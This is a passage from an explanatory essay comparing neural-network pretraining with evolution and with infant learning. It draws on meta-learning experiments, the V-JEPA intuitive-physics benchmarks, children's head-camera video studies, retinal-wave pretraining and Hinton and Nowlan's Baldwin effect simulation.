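Meta-learning can also give a network a prior that researchers chose. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) does this to study how people learn languages from so little data. Bayesian models can learn simple artificial languages from a few examples, but they become too slow for millions of words of real speech. Neural networks can handle that much speech but need more examples to learn from.

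McCoy and Griffiths expressed the bias they wanted as a program that assembles artificial languages from a few building blocks and favours simple combinations. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, the same kind of repetition as in "under the vase on the table in the library". They then drew 25,000 languages from the program and used MAML to train an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. In each inner loop, a copy of the network trained on 10 to 200 strings from one language. The outer loop then adjusted the starting weights based on the copy's errors on other strings from that language.

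They tested the trained network on 56 artificial languages kept out of this training. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian learner did, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The trained network also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took up to seven days.

The next test used 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. With all the data, the special starting weights reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. They helped much more when data was scarce. A small network trained on a thirty-second of the text reached 51.2 with them, compared with 57.4 from random weights. The special weights behaved as a prior should, mattering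 less as evidence accumulated.

The network was also better at handling deeply repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Repetition was one of the building blocks of the artificial languages. On a set of sentence pairs that also covered many other points of grammar, the advantage almost disappeared once the researchers removed the items on repetition, so the prior helped mostly where they had built something relevant into it.

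McCoy and Griffiths call their method prior-training to distinguish it from pretraining. They describe pretraining as a form of learning, which provides information that gives a network a head start on a later task, and prior-training as a form of learning to learn. Prior-training directly optimises how a network will generalise from new data, while pretraining affects this only as a by-product. They also tried ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages, pooled into one data set, and it worked substantially worse.

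This result depends on the network having to learn each new language by changing its weights. Pooled pretraining had never measured how well the weights would respond to such changes. In-context learning is different, because pretraining does measure a language model's predictions after it has processed earlier text. The same pretraining run can therefore be an outer loop for in-context learning but only a head start for fine-tuning. Shuvaev's group saw such a head start when their compressed "genome" gave a network good initial scores on photographs without making it learn any faster.

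McCoy and Griffiths object to using a model like ChatGPT to represent a newborn. If it learned a language quickly, nobody could tell whether its biases or its earlier experience with languages was responsible. They also note that their whole set of artificial languages came from one 21-kilobyte file of code, while a typical pretraining set holds hundreds of gigabytes of text. The human genome has room for about 37,000 such files, so a prior of this kind could easily pass through the genomic bottleneck, though this does not show that one did. They use meta-learning as a tool and do not claim that human biases arose that way or that they are stored as initial connection strengths.

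### Evolving the ability to learn

MAML finds good starting weights by gradient descent, which evolution cannot use. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2025) replaced the outer loop with simulated natural selection. Each network in a population first trained on a task by gradient descent, and the most successful networks then reproduced. Their offspring inherited the weights the parent had before training, with random noise added, so learning could influence which networks reproduced but was not itself inherited. Shuvaev's method, by contrast, wrote learned weights back into the genome.

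In one of the tasks, the networks had to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly and sing. The population evolved for 4,000 generations, and every network trained for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, in each generation. The untrained offspring never became good at the task, and their error stayed the same or rose. Yet when the researchers trained them fully, they reached over 99 per cent accuracy after 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Evolution had made the networks quick to learn something they could not do at birth. This faster learning is one predicted result of the Baldwin effect, the name biologists give to the influence of learning on the course of evolution.

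The same mismatch appeared when the networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, no better than untrained ones. But their movements matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict. Psychologists' tests of what a newborn can do may likewise miss part of what it has inherited.

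eLife published Midler and Vazquez (2026) with public reviews in August 2026, rating the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery because it is close to MAML and even closer to ES-MAML, a 2020 version with an evolutionary outer loop. The reviewer also noted that Hinton and Nowlan had already separated inherited from learned weights in 1987.

A more important objection for the analogy is that the networks evolved on the same task they later learned, whereas evolution prepares animals for a range of problems. The reviewers suggested evolving networks on many tasks and then giving them one to learn. The evolved weights may simply have pushed the network's representations of the different items far apart, as one reviewer suspected, which would make this set of facts easy to learn but might not help with anything else. The experiment shows that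 selection on learners can speed up learning without the genes encoding what is learned, but not that it produces a generally better learner.

It also shows how much training such an outer loop requires. Even if we count only one network per generation, evolution used 400,000 epochs to shorten later training by about 1,450. That is worthwhile only if a great many learners start from the result, as the members of a species or the users of a pretrained model do.

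### Researchers as a further loop

Pretraining takes place inside another process of selection. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) argue that modern language models are the product of two optimisations, training and the competition among models, in which laboratories try out many designs, rank them on benchmarks (standard tests) and develop the winners further. Chemla and Nefdt compare this competition to natural selection, with benchmark scores as fitness, but acknowledge that biological evolution is blind, while engineers have goals and insights.

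The loop matters because a model's design affects what it infers from its data. Chemla and Nefdt cite a study in which different architectures received the same ambiguous examples. Transformers seemed to infer a hierarchical rule, as people tend to do in language, while some other networks inferred one based on word order. A researcher who keeps the designs that do well on grammar tests therefore also selects biases that suit human languages.

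Benchmarks contribute to this selection even when nobody trains on them. If a test shows that language models handle a construction badly, developers have a reason to prefer a later design that handles it well. That design's success on the test is then partly due to selection, although the model may never have seen the test. For this reason, Chemla and Nefdt deny that a model's success shows that language needs no special biases. To show that, researchers would have to draw learners at random from those without a bias for language and find that they learn as people do from the same input. The argument also applies to BabyLM, because years of competition on language tasks had already shaped its entrants' architectures.

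The strength of this selection is hard to estimate. Chemla and Nefdt count millions of tested models, but only very roughly, by multiplying thousands of laboratories by dozens or hundreds of models a year over a few decades. Picking the best of 16 designs supplies at most 4 bits of information, so a thousand such choices supply at most 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte. Engineers contribute much more by working out what to try. The comparison with selection is therefore a sound warning about what a model's success can prove, but a weaker explanation of where its design came from.

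### When a training run is an outer loop

The experiments and the coin example suggest four conditions under which a training run works as an outer loop that produces a learner:

1. The data contain many different tasks, and the early part of each one carries information about the rest.
2. Something in the system changes in response to the early part, either its weights or its activations.
3. The training program measures the error after this change and uses it to adjust what all the tasks share.
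4. The tasks vary enough that learning a new one works better than recognising an old one.

The conventionally pretrained network in the sine-wave test failed the second condition during pretraining because it handled each point separately. The evolved networks of Midler and Vazquez met the second and third conditions but had only one task. For in-context learning, pretraining on text meets the first three. How far it meets the fourth depends on the training text and the kind of task, so a model may learn one task in context and only recognise another. For learning that changes the weights, such as fine-tuning, ordinary pretraining fails the third condition, and any gain in learning speed is a by-product.

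Evolution can meet all four conditions, with successive learners sharing genes. So can the early years of a child who gets better at learning new games by learning many of them. Evidence that pretraining is an outer loop therefore cannot show whether it is more like evolution or more like a child's learning.

The conditions also indicate what each loop will learn. In the coin example, the weights stored whatever was true of all the coins, and the inner loop only had to find the bias of the particular coin. Similarly, a video model trained on many clips has to estimate a ball's speed from the frames it receives, because the speed differs from one clip to the next. But a ball continues to exist behind a screen in nearly every clip, so training can build this expectation into the weights.

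## How comparisons with infants change with the analogy

Garrido and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA had this expectation and several others about objects. People who compare pretraining to evolution and people who compare it to childhood can agree on the results and still draw opposite conclusions about babies, because they disagree about which network corresponds to a newborn.

### Measuring a network's surprise

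V-JEPA has an encoder, which describes a video clip with lists of numbers, and a predictor, which fills in the descriptions of the missing parts. A second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's, processes the whole clip and produces the descriptions the predictor should match. Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it tends to keep predictable details, such as the path of a ball, and drop unpredictable ones, such as the exact pattern of light on moving leaves.

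In the tests, the network predicts the rest of a short window, usually 16 frames long, from its first few frames. Its surprise at time t is

S(t) = ‖predicted description − actual description‖₁

The bars mean that the program takes the difference between each predicted number and the actual one, ignores the signs and adds up the results. If the prediction were (0.2, 0.9) and the actual description (0.3, 0.5), the surprise would be 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The program moves the window along the video two frames at a time and averages the surprise.

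An impossible event changes a video's average surprise very little. In the object permanence videos of IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, the average was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Scenes also differ in how predictable they are, so the average works best for matched pairs identical except for the impossible event. For single videos, Garrido and colleagues instead used the highest surprise at any moment. By this measure, a randomly chosen impossible video for object permanence scored lower than a randomly chosen possible one 19 per cent of the time. The comparable error rate for human judges was 24 per cent.

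The researchers also had to choose how many frames the network receives before it predicts. For each concept, they used the number that gave the best score, although they point out that nobody tells an infant which concept an experiment is about. With a single setting for all concepts, the scores fell, but V-JEPA still performed above chance.

### What V-JEPA learned from video

On matched pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the largest V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more concepts, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. A network that predicts missing pixels instead of descriptions did little better than untrained networks, as did two large models that answer questions about videos in words.

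The next table gives the results by concept for a smaller V-JEPA trained only on HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials. The scores are averages over five trained and twenty untrained copies.

| Concept | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| | GRASP | 71% | 54% |
| | InfLevel-lab | 72% | 53% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
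| | GRASP | 65% | 55% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Objects need support to stay up | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Moving objects don't change course by themselves | GRASP | 62% | 54% |
| Objects keep their colour; solid objects don't pass through each other; a hit object moves | GRASP | No significant gain | |
| Dropped objects fall; solid objects don't pass through each other | InfLevel-lab | No significant gain | |

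Some of these failures may have little to do with knowledge of objects. In the InfLevel-lab tests of gravity and solidity, an earlier clip shows how a container is built, such as whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it no longer has this information when the test comes. The failures on collision and solidity in GRASP are harder to explain this way. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects itself to understand how they interact.

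V-JEPA's performance depended heavily on the content of its training videos. A version trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, scored close to chance on IntPhys. Training on tutorials worked best, and a version trained on only 128 hours of them scored above 70 per cent on every concept in IntPhys.

### Which network is the newborn?

Garrido and colleagues conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics "does not require hardwired core knowledge". Elsewhere they limit the claim to deep learning systems, and the evidence supports this narrower claim well for the concepts V-JEPA learned. The network succeeded only after training, so the ability came from training. The result is also evidence against the view that video contains too little information for a general-purpose learner to discover that hidden objects persist. Neither point depends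 on an analogy with biology.

A claim about human infants does depend on an analogy. In the childhood reading, the newborn is the untrained network, and V-JEPA's training corresponds to months of watching, which would be the helpless months in the account by Cusack and colleagues. On this reading, the result weakens a common argument for nativism, that infants know about objects too early to have learned about them. It still doesn't show that infants do learn this, because animals can have innately what a network can learn. For example, a network could presumably learn from video that a looming shape means danger, but mice react to such a shape without having to learn.

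If pretraining is like evolution, the trained network corresponds to a newborn. V-JEPA then shows how a long series of small adjustments could build expectations about objects into a learner before its own life begins. Nativists could welcome this, since they have to explain where core knowledge came from. The word "hardwired" fits the trained network quite well, because its weights cannot change during the test. Under this analogy, the experiment does not help settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists.

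Applying the conclusion to babies therefore means assuming that pretraining is like a child's learning. That assumption is defensible for V-JEPA, which learned by watching, as a baby can, and whose training corrected each wrong prediction, which natural selection doesn't do. But evolution has had more time to build in knowledge of objects than any other knowledge, so the comparison with evolution is also at its most plausible here. Evidence about real newborns would help more than further arguments about V-JEPA.

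### What newborns and chicks can do

Taken literally, the two analogies predict different performance from newborns. If pretraining is like a child's learning, newborns resemble untrained networks, so they should fail at first and improve with experience. If it is like evolution, they resemble trained networks, so they should succeed from the start and change little afterwards.

Human newborns seem to fit the first prediction, since they appear to see two pieces where four-month-olds see one partly hidden object. But Spelke points out that an infant must see which surfaces are nearer and how they move before grouping them into objects. Experimenters therefore added depth cues that newborns can detect. The newborns still failed to see one object, so poor depth perception is an unlikely cause, but their weak motion perception remains a possible one.

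Infants' expectations keep changing, which also counts against the second prediction. Infants of three or four months can tell two touching objects apart if they move differently or lie at different depths, but they rely much less than adults do on regularities in shape and colour. They also lose track when several objects are hidden at once. Spelke herself considers positions between the two extremes more plausible than either, so this evidence mainly rules out the view that newborns have everything an adult has.

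Even if newborns failed, that would not refute the evolution reading, because genes can produce an ability that appears only when the brain matures. Similarly, the evolved networks of Midler and Vazquez inherited a readiness to learn that did not show in their performance before training. The evolution reading is therefore harder to test than the literal prediction suggests.

The newly hatched chicks that recognised a partly hidden triangle give clearer evidence, since chicks see and move well from the start. Spelke adds that newborn chicks can find hidden objects in search tasks that human infants fail at several months old. Garrido and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Justin Wood, who reported that newborn chickens form stable representations of objects as soon as they see them. This stability could be inherited, but the chicks in such studies see an object before the test, so it could also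 come from very fast learning.

Researchers can separate these explanations by studying chicks. A cage containing only a hanging triangle is easy to simulate, so they can train a network from random weights on roughly what the chick saw and give both the same test. If the network also recognises the partly hidden triangle, a general-purpose learner could have learned to do this from the chick's experience, which weakens the case for innate knowledge. If the network fails where the chick succeeds, the chick probably started with something the network lacked, though that might be a better way of learning rather than knowledge about objects.

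Experiments that raise animals under controlled conditions don't always support nativism. O'Doherty cites a study by Arcaro and colleagues (2017), who found that animals have to see faces to develop the brain regions that specialise in them. How much is inherited may therefore differ between perceiving faces and understanding hidden objects, and one experiment cannot settle the question for perception in general.

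Nobody can raise human infants in an empty room, but O'Doherty points to natural differences such as premature birth. By its due date, a baby born eight weeks early has already had eight weeks of visual experience. An expectation that depends on experience should appear at about the same time after birth in premature and full-term babies, while one that depends on maturation should appear at about the same time after conception. Children born with cataracts offer another comparison. After surgery restores their sight, their vision regains its sharpness, but they remain worse at processing the arrangement of features in a face. Similar tests with hidden objects would give more direct evidence about what is innate in humans than any V-JEPA score.

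### A harder test of the same expectations

V-JEPA's success also meant that IntPhys was now too easy to be very useful. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a test that has more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. The new test covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their form).

Each scene comes as four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or doesn't, and the ball either changes course or carries on. Carrying on is normal on the empty path but impossible when the brick is in the way, so a model cannot pass by preferring one kind of movement.

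The V-JEPA that scored 98 per cent on IntPhys scored 53.75 per cent here. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.51 per cent, the highest score of any model that Bordes and colleagues tested. Human judges got 96.44 per cent right, even though they rated the videos one at a time, which is harder than comparing matched pairs. The main test has 506 pairs, so a model that guesses will score between about 45.6 and 54.4 per cent 95 times out of 100. V-JEPA's score is within this range and V-JEPA 2's is above it. However, for most models the researchers reported only the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, which somewhat inflates the scores.

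This result limits the claim about core knowledge on either reading, because V-JEPA's acquired expectations did not carry over to richer scenes. It is weaker evidence about how V-JEPA compares with infants. The human judges were not infants, and a network that retains information about an object for only a few seconds cannot register the object's failure to return as unexpected. A low score may therefore reflect poor memory, just as a two-month-old's failure may reflect poor eyesight.

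Later systems have not done much better when researchers measure the models' own predictions. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, built a model that turns the changes in a video into a sequence of symbols and calculates how probable that sequence is. It scored 56.34 per cent by choosing the more probable video in each pair, slightly below V-JEPA 2's result, which their comparison table leaves out. PhiZero also learned partly from simulated videos and started from a model pretrained on pictures and text, so it would be a poor model of an infant even if it had succeeded.

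*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) looked for information about physics inside the networks. The researchers froze several video networks and trained small classifiers on their internal representations to separate possible from impossible videos. They counted a scene as correct only if the classifier ranked both possible videos above both impossible ones, which a random ranking would do one time in six. The best classifier, which used a network called VideoMAE, got 73.9 per cent of scenes right. The best one for V-JEPA 2 got 66.0 per cent, though its results varied widely between runs.

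*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that classifiers judging one video at a time were roughly 55 to 68 per cent accurate. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58 per cent accuracy for a simple classifier based on V-JEPA 2, and distinguishes this from whether the network's own prediction error detects violations.

These classifiers show that a network can contain information about impossible events that isn't reflected in its surprise. However, they learned from videos that people had labelled as possible or impossible, and infants receive no such labels. A comparison with infants' looking times should therefore use the network's own surprise, while a classifier can help explain why that surprise is low.

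### Recordings from children's cameras

In the childhood reading, the natural next step is to replace the online tutorials with what children see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA from random weights on SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of head-camera video from three children. They then tested it on IntPhys 2 along with three other networks:

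| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |
| People | | 0.96 |

The differences between the networks are too small to mean much, because guessing could produce any of these four scores. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that networks may also need information about a child's own movements. They describe the children's recordings as 0.01 per cent of the amount used for the leading model, but 472 hours is about 0.03 per cent of 1.73 million. The smaller figure fits the 128 hours of tutorials better. The error doesn't affect their argument, because the leading model still used thousands of times as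 much video as the children's recordings provided.

The experiment is less informative about children than its training data suggests. The recordings begin when the children are six months old, but infants between three and six months old already expect hidden objects to persist, so they can't have learned this from what they saw later. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that 472 hours is far less than children see. A bigger problem is that V-JEPA 2 failed too, despite training on thousands of times as much video. When every network fails a test, we can't tell from the scores whether children's recordings are better or worse than tutorials, or whether movement is what the networks lack.

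A model from Stanford had more success with children's recordings, though on an easier test. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from 34 children. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another, taken less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible pieces of the later one mainly add information about what has moved.

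The researchers can then extract information about objects from the network without training it further. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift a small patch of the cup in the input and check which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move with it. They also made a short physics test in which a hand moves one or two objects, sometimes by pulling away whatever supports them. BabyZWM scored close to 100 per cent in most categories, as did the standard V-JEPA 2, but a version of V-JEPA 2 trained only on the children's recordings did not.

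This contrast shows how much the result depends on the learner. If researchers had trained only V-JEPA 2 on the recordings, they might have concluded that the recordings lacked the necessary information. A failure like the one in the SAYCam experiment therefore shows that a particular network could not learn something from a child's video, but not whether a child could.

The physics test was fairly lenient, however. It counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and it showed the network where the hand would end up. The test also left out object permanence, because the network processes only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones. BabyZWM's success therefore doesn't resolve the doubts that IntPhys 2 raised about hidden objects.

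Aw and colleagues take a position between nativism and empiricism, which they call "architectural nativism". They treat the architecture, the learning rule and the procedures for querying the network as innate, and everything stored in the weights as learned. They suggest that evolution may have supplied the procedures as fixed circuits, compact enough to fit within the genome's limited capacity. But the procedure for finding a cup relies on the principle that parts moving together belong to one object. Four-month-olds use the same principle to see a partly hidden object as whole, so the model's innate part includes some of what nativists call core knowledge.

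On the evolution reading, a network with random weights has no counterpart in an infant's life, so training it on a toddler's video doesn't model a toddler. A researcher who accepts this reading would first pretrain a network on a large, varied dataset, test it as the equivalent of a newborn, and only then continue training it on one child's recordings. What the network could do before the second stage would correspond to innate ability, and any improvement during that stage would correspond to learning.

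### Converting hours into waking time

To compare figures such as 128 hours with a baby's age, Aw and colleagues assume about ten waking hours a day, which gives the following equivalents. Young babies are awake for less time than that, so the figure for a four-month-old is probably too high.

| Video | Hours | Waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest V-JEPA training set (Garrido and colleagues) | 128 | 13 days |
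| One child's recordings (Aw and colleagues) | 132 | 13 days |
| Three children's recordings (Su and colleagues) | 472 | 47 days |
| Recordings from 34 children (Aw and colleagues) | 868 | 87 days |
| What a four-month-old has seen | 1,200 | 4 months |
| All of HowTo100M | About 130,000 | 36 years |
| V-JEPA 2's training set | 1.73 million | 474 years |

By this count, the smallest V-JEPA learned about hidden objects from 128 hours of video, roughly a tenth of what a four-month-old has seen. But the training program replayed the video about 2,000 times, so the network processed the equivalent of 72 years of waking life, about 220 times as much as the baby. The 128 hours is the right figure for judging whether the videos contain enough information. Whether a learner of this kind could acquire the ability in four months depends on the total including replays, which suggests that V-JEPA could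 not.

Replaying recordings may not be essential for simpler abilities. Aw and colleagues also trained a network on a single child's recordings only once, in order of age. They shuffled the clips within periods of up to a day to roughly imitate how memories might be reordered during sleep. This network did about as well on their tests as the one that could revisit the child's recordings. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a child's situation, although the child was between 9 and 30 months old and the tests did not involve hidden objects.

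The number of hours also doesn't measure how varied the experience is. The 128 hours of tutorials came from about 1,200 videos, while a baby spends most of its time in a few rooms. Seeing fewer places need not be a disadvantage. When Garrido and colleagues shrank their training set, keeping a few whole videos worked better than keeping a short stretch from the middle of every video. The whole videos showed fewer places, but they may have worked better because each contained more kinds of movement. Babies also see a lot of movement in a few places.

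All these conversions assume that pretraining is like a child's learning. If it is more like evolution, 128 hours of video is not equivalent to 13 days of a baby's life, and the 474-year figure for V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that networks learn more slowly than children.

### What each reading allows

The order in which a network acquires its abilities raises the same problem as the hours. BabyZWM reached most of its final score on the physics test within the first 9 per cent of training, but took about 70 per cent to become equally good at separating objects from their surroundings. If pretraining is like childhood, this order is a prediction about infants that researchers could check. Aw and colleagues warn that the order depends partly on how hard each test is, and that nobody has yet given infants and models properly matched tests.

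V-JEPA does very well on support but shows no significant gain on collision, whereas Spelke reports that young infants expect objects to change their motion on contact. This difference counts against V-JEPA as a model of a child's learning, but not against the evolution analogy, which doesn't predict that abilities will appear in the same order in a network's training and in a baby's first year.

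The intermediate reading, on which part of pretraining stands for inheritance and part for experience, allows the fewest conclusions. A final score combines the two parts, so we can't infer anything specific about infants from it until we decide where one part ends and the other begins. The table shows what a result like V-JEPA's supports on each reading.

| Question about infants | Childhood reading | Evolution reading | Intermediate reading |
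|---|---|---|---|
| Could they learn it by watching? | Yes, if they learn as well as the network and see similar things. A network's failure settles little. | Unknown. The result shows how evolution could have built it in. | Perhaps, with some help from inheritance. |
| How much experience do they need? | A rough estimate, which depends on whether replays count. | No estimate. They may need none. | No estimate until someone separates inheritance from experience. |
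| Is it innate in humans? | It need not be, but it still could be. | The result is compatible with either answer. | The result is compatible with either answer. |
| At what age does it appear? | The order in training predicts the order in infancy, if the tests match. | The order in pretraining predicts nothing. Later training on a child's video might. | Only the part of training that stands for childhood can predict anything. |

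## Whether the line between innate and learned survives

The evolution, childhood and intermediate readings all assume that we can distinguish what a learner inherits from what it learns. If there is no real difference between the two, it makes little sense to ask which of them pretraining resembles. There are three arguments against a real difference: that evolution is itself a kind of learning, that animals begin to learn before they have any experience of the world, and that learned abilities can become innate over generations.

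### Innate knowledge as ancestral learning

Empiricists missed an opportunity when the theory of evolution appeared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012). They held that all knowledge comes from experience, and they could have added that experience also shaped whatever is innate in us, though it was our ancestors' experience and not our own. This argument has two premises:

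1. Selection shaped whatever is innate in an animal, through what happened to its ancestors.
2. Selection of this kind is a way of learning from experience.

If pretraining is like both evolution and a child's learning, "innate" only means "learned earlier, by a slower process". Hierarchical Bayes seems to support this, since a learner's prior for one task can come from data on earlier tasks.

The second premise uses "learning" loosely, because genes don't record what an ancestor found out, such as the location of a waterhole. Even if we accept the premise, the argument shows only that the lineage learned something, not that each animal has to learn it again, just as an heir doesn't have to earn the money he inherits.

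Calling everything learned would also hide a question that psychologists want to answer, which is how much babies have to learn. The encyclopedia entry describes three possibilities. Humans may have lost the innate knowledge of their animal ancestors and become blank slates with an unusually powerful ability to learn. They may have kept this knowledge and advanced further mainly by learning. Or evolution may have added more innate knowledge in the human line. Our ancestors' experience shaped us in all three cases, but the amount left for babies to learn would be very different.

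### Training signals that the body makes

Before a young mammal can see, nerve cells in its retina fire without any light. This activity, called retinal waves, starts at random places and spreads to neighbouring cells. Cells close together fire at nearly the same time, and cells far apart usually don't, so the timing carries information about where each cell is. A brain that strengthens connections between cells that fire together can use this timing to build an orderly map of the retina before it receives any images. Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues explain in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023) that experiments and simulations suggest retinal waves help the fibres from the eye find the right places in the brain.

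Sleeping newborns produce a similar signal with their muscles. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) report that eight-day-old rats twitch their limbs and whiskers hundreds of thousands of times a day during active sleep. Each twitch sends sensation back to the brain, and some of it reaches the motor cortex. The motor cortex doesn't control movement yet, so its cells fire after a twitch, not before. It first forms a map of sensations from the body, and the map it later uses to control movement lines up with this one. Human babies seem to develop similarly. A stroke in the cortex can paralyse an adult at once, but after a similar stroke around birth, the disability usually doesn't appear for at least six months.

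These signals are the basis of the second argument against the distinction:

1. When patterns of activity change a brain's connections in a lasting and useful way, the brain is learning.
2. Brains change in this way before they have any experience of the outside world, using activity that the body produces.
3. Whatever is in place before an animal experiences the outside world is innate.

The map of the retina would then be both learned and innate.

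Several groups have tested how much a network can learn from retinal waves. In *ReWaRD*, Cappell, Stoll and colleagues (2023) generated about 8 million pictures of simulated waves, using 4,096 combinations of settings for features such as size and speed. They trained an image network to recognise which combination produced each picture, then trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. For comparison, they gave other networks a different first stage or none.

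| First stage of training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3% |
| Simulated retinal waves | 72.3% |
| Computer-generated fractals | 71.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 79.5% |

The waves gave the network nearly two thirds of the benefit of ImageNet, although it had not yet seen any photographs. Fractals, which no retina produces, helped almost as much, so the benefit may be available from many kinds of structured picture. It also depended on the later training. When Cappell and colleagues used ImageNet for the second stage, the waves raised accuracy from 68.2 to 71.0 per cent at one learning rate. At a higher rate, the network that started from random weights did slightly better, reaching 72.4 per cent compared with 71.8 for the network trained first on waves.

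Cappell and colleagues gave their network a label for every wave, which a developing brain is unlikely to receive. Ligeralde and colleagues instead used about 60,000 unlabelled frames from recordings of four mouse retinas, and trained a network to represent consecutive frames similarly and distant ones differently. They then froze its weights and trained only a final layer on photographs. Training on the waves helped most with recognising pictures shifted sideways or up and down, and only slightly with ordinary classification. When the researchers shuffled the frames in time, the network did worse on shifted pictures than a network with random weights, which suggests that the original network had learned something from how waves move.

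Both groups used convolutional networks, which are built to treat neighbouring pixels as related. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, used transformers, which have much less of this built in. They trained them on up to 160,000 simulated wave images, rewarding similar descriptions of images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of one another. The early layers became sensitive to the direction of edges, while the later ones responded to larger areas of the picture and grouped new objects by shape more than by colour. Newborn animals' visual systems have the same three features, none of which appeared in the transformers when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

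Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. Their experiment shows that waves can produce this organisation in a network, but not where the waves come from. In an animal, genes help to build the retina that produces the waves, and the researchers' simulator used settings based on recordings from chicks.

Genes could also influence what a brain learns by changing the signal it practises on. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024), for example, a random process supplies a network's inputs before it meets its environment, and the network changes its connections by the same rules it will use later. The outer loop adjusts this random process too, including its average values and speed of fluctuation. Genes that specify a retina that makes waves and a general rule for changing connections could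 organise a very large number of synapses, which would help overcome the genomic bottleneck.

Retinal waves show that an ability can be both learned and present before any experience of the world, so "learned" and "innate" are not always opposites. But tuning by signals from the animal's own body still differs from tuning by the outside world, because the waves carry information about which retinal cells are neighbours but not about what the animal's mother looks like.

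### How learning can become innate

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the Baldwin effect, in which learning influences which genes spread. Each simulated animal had a brain with 20 possible connections. Only one combination of settings was useful, and an animal with 19 correct settings was no better off than one with none. Selection alone could therefore do little better than try the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations at random.

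Each connection had its own gene, which came in three forms. A 1 set the connection correctly from birth, a 0 set it wrongly, and a ? left a switch that the animal could set during its life. According to *How to Shift Bias*, a later account of the simulation, there were 1,000 animals at the start, and each gene had a 25 per cent chance of being a 1, 25 per cent of being a 0 and 50 per cent of being a ?.

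Learning was as simple as possible. An animal had 1,000 trials, and on each one it set all its switches at random. If it hit on the good combination, it kept it. An animal with k switches and no 0s had a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ on each trial, while an animal with even one 0 could never succeed. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write the fitness of a successful learner as

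F = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

where g is the trial on which it succeeded. An animal that needed 100 trials had a fitness of 18.1. One born with all 20 connections correct had a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. Fitter animals were more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' genes, including the question marks, but not the settings that the parents had found.

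Only about three of the first 1,000 animals would have had no 0s. Those that found the good combination had many more offspring than the rest, so the 0s soon disappeared from the population. Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's population never solved the problem. Learning helped because it let animals benefit from being close to the solution. An animal with ten correct genes and ten switches had a good chance of finding the rest, whereas without learning its ten correct genes would have given it no advantage.

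Many question marks remained, however, because of the fitness rule. If an animal has ten ?s and no 0s, replacing one ? with a 1 roughly halves the number of trials it needs and raises its average fitness by about 48 per cent. If it has only one ? left, it needs two trials on average, and replacing that ? raises its fitness by about 0.2 per cent. Selection therefore barely favours an animal born with the ability over one that learns it almost at once.

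*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) replicated the loss of 0s. Fontanari and Santos argue that this result shows only that selection favours the ability to learn. To show that a learned ability had become innate, the question marks would also have to disappear. They therefore ran the simulation many times, each time until all the animals were genetically identical. Animals born with all 20 correct settings took over in 16.7 per cent of the runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen about once in ten million runs.

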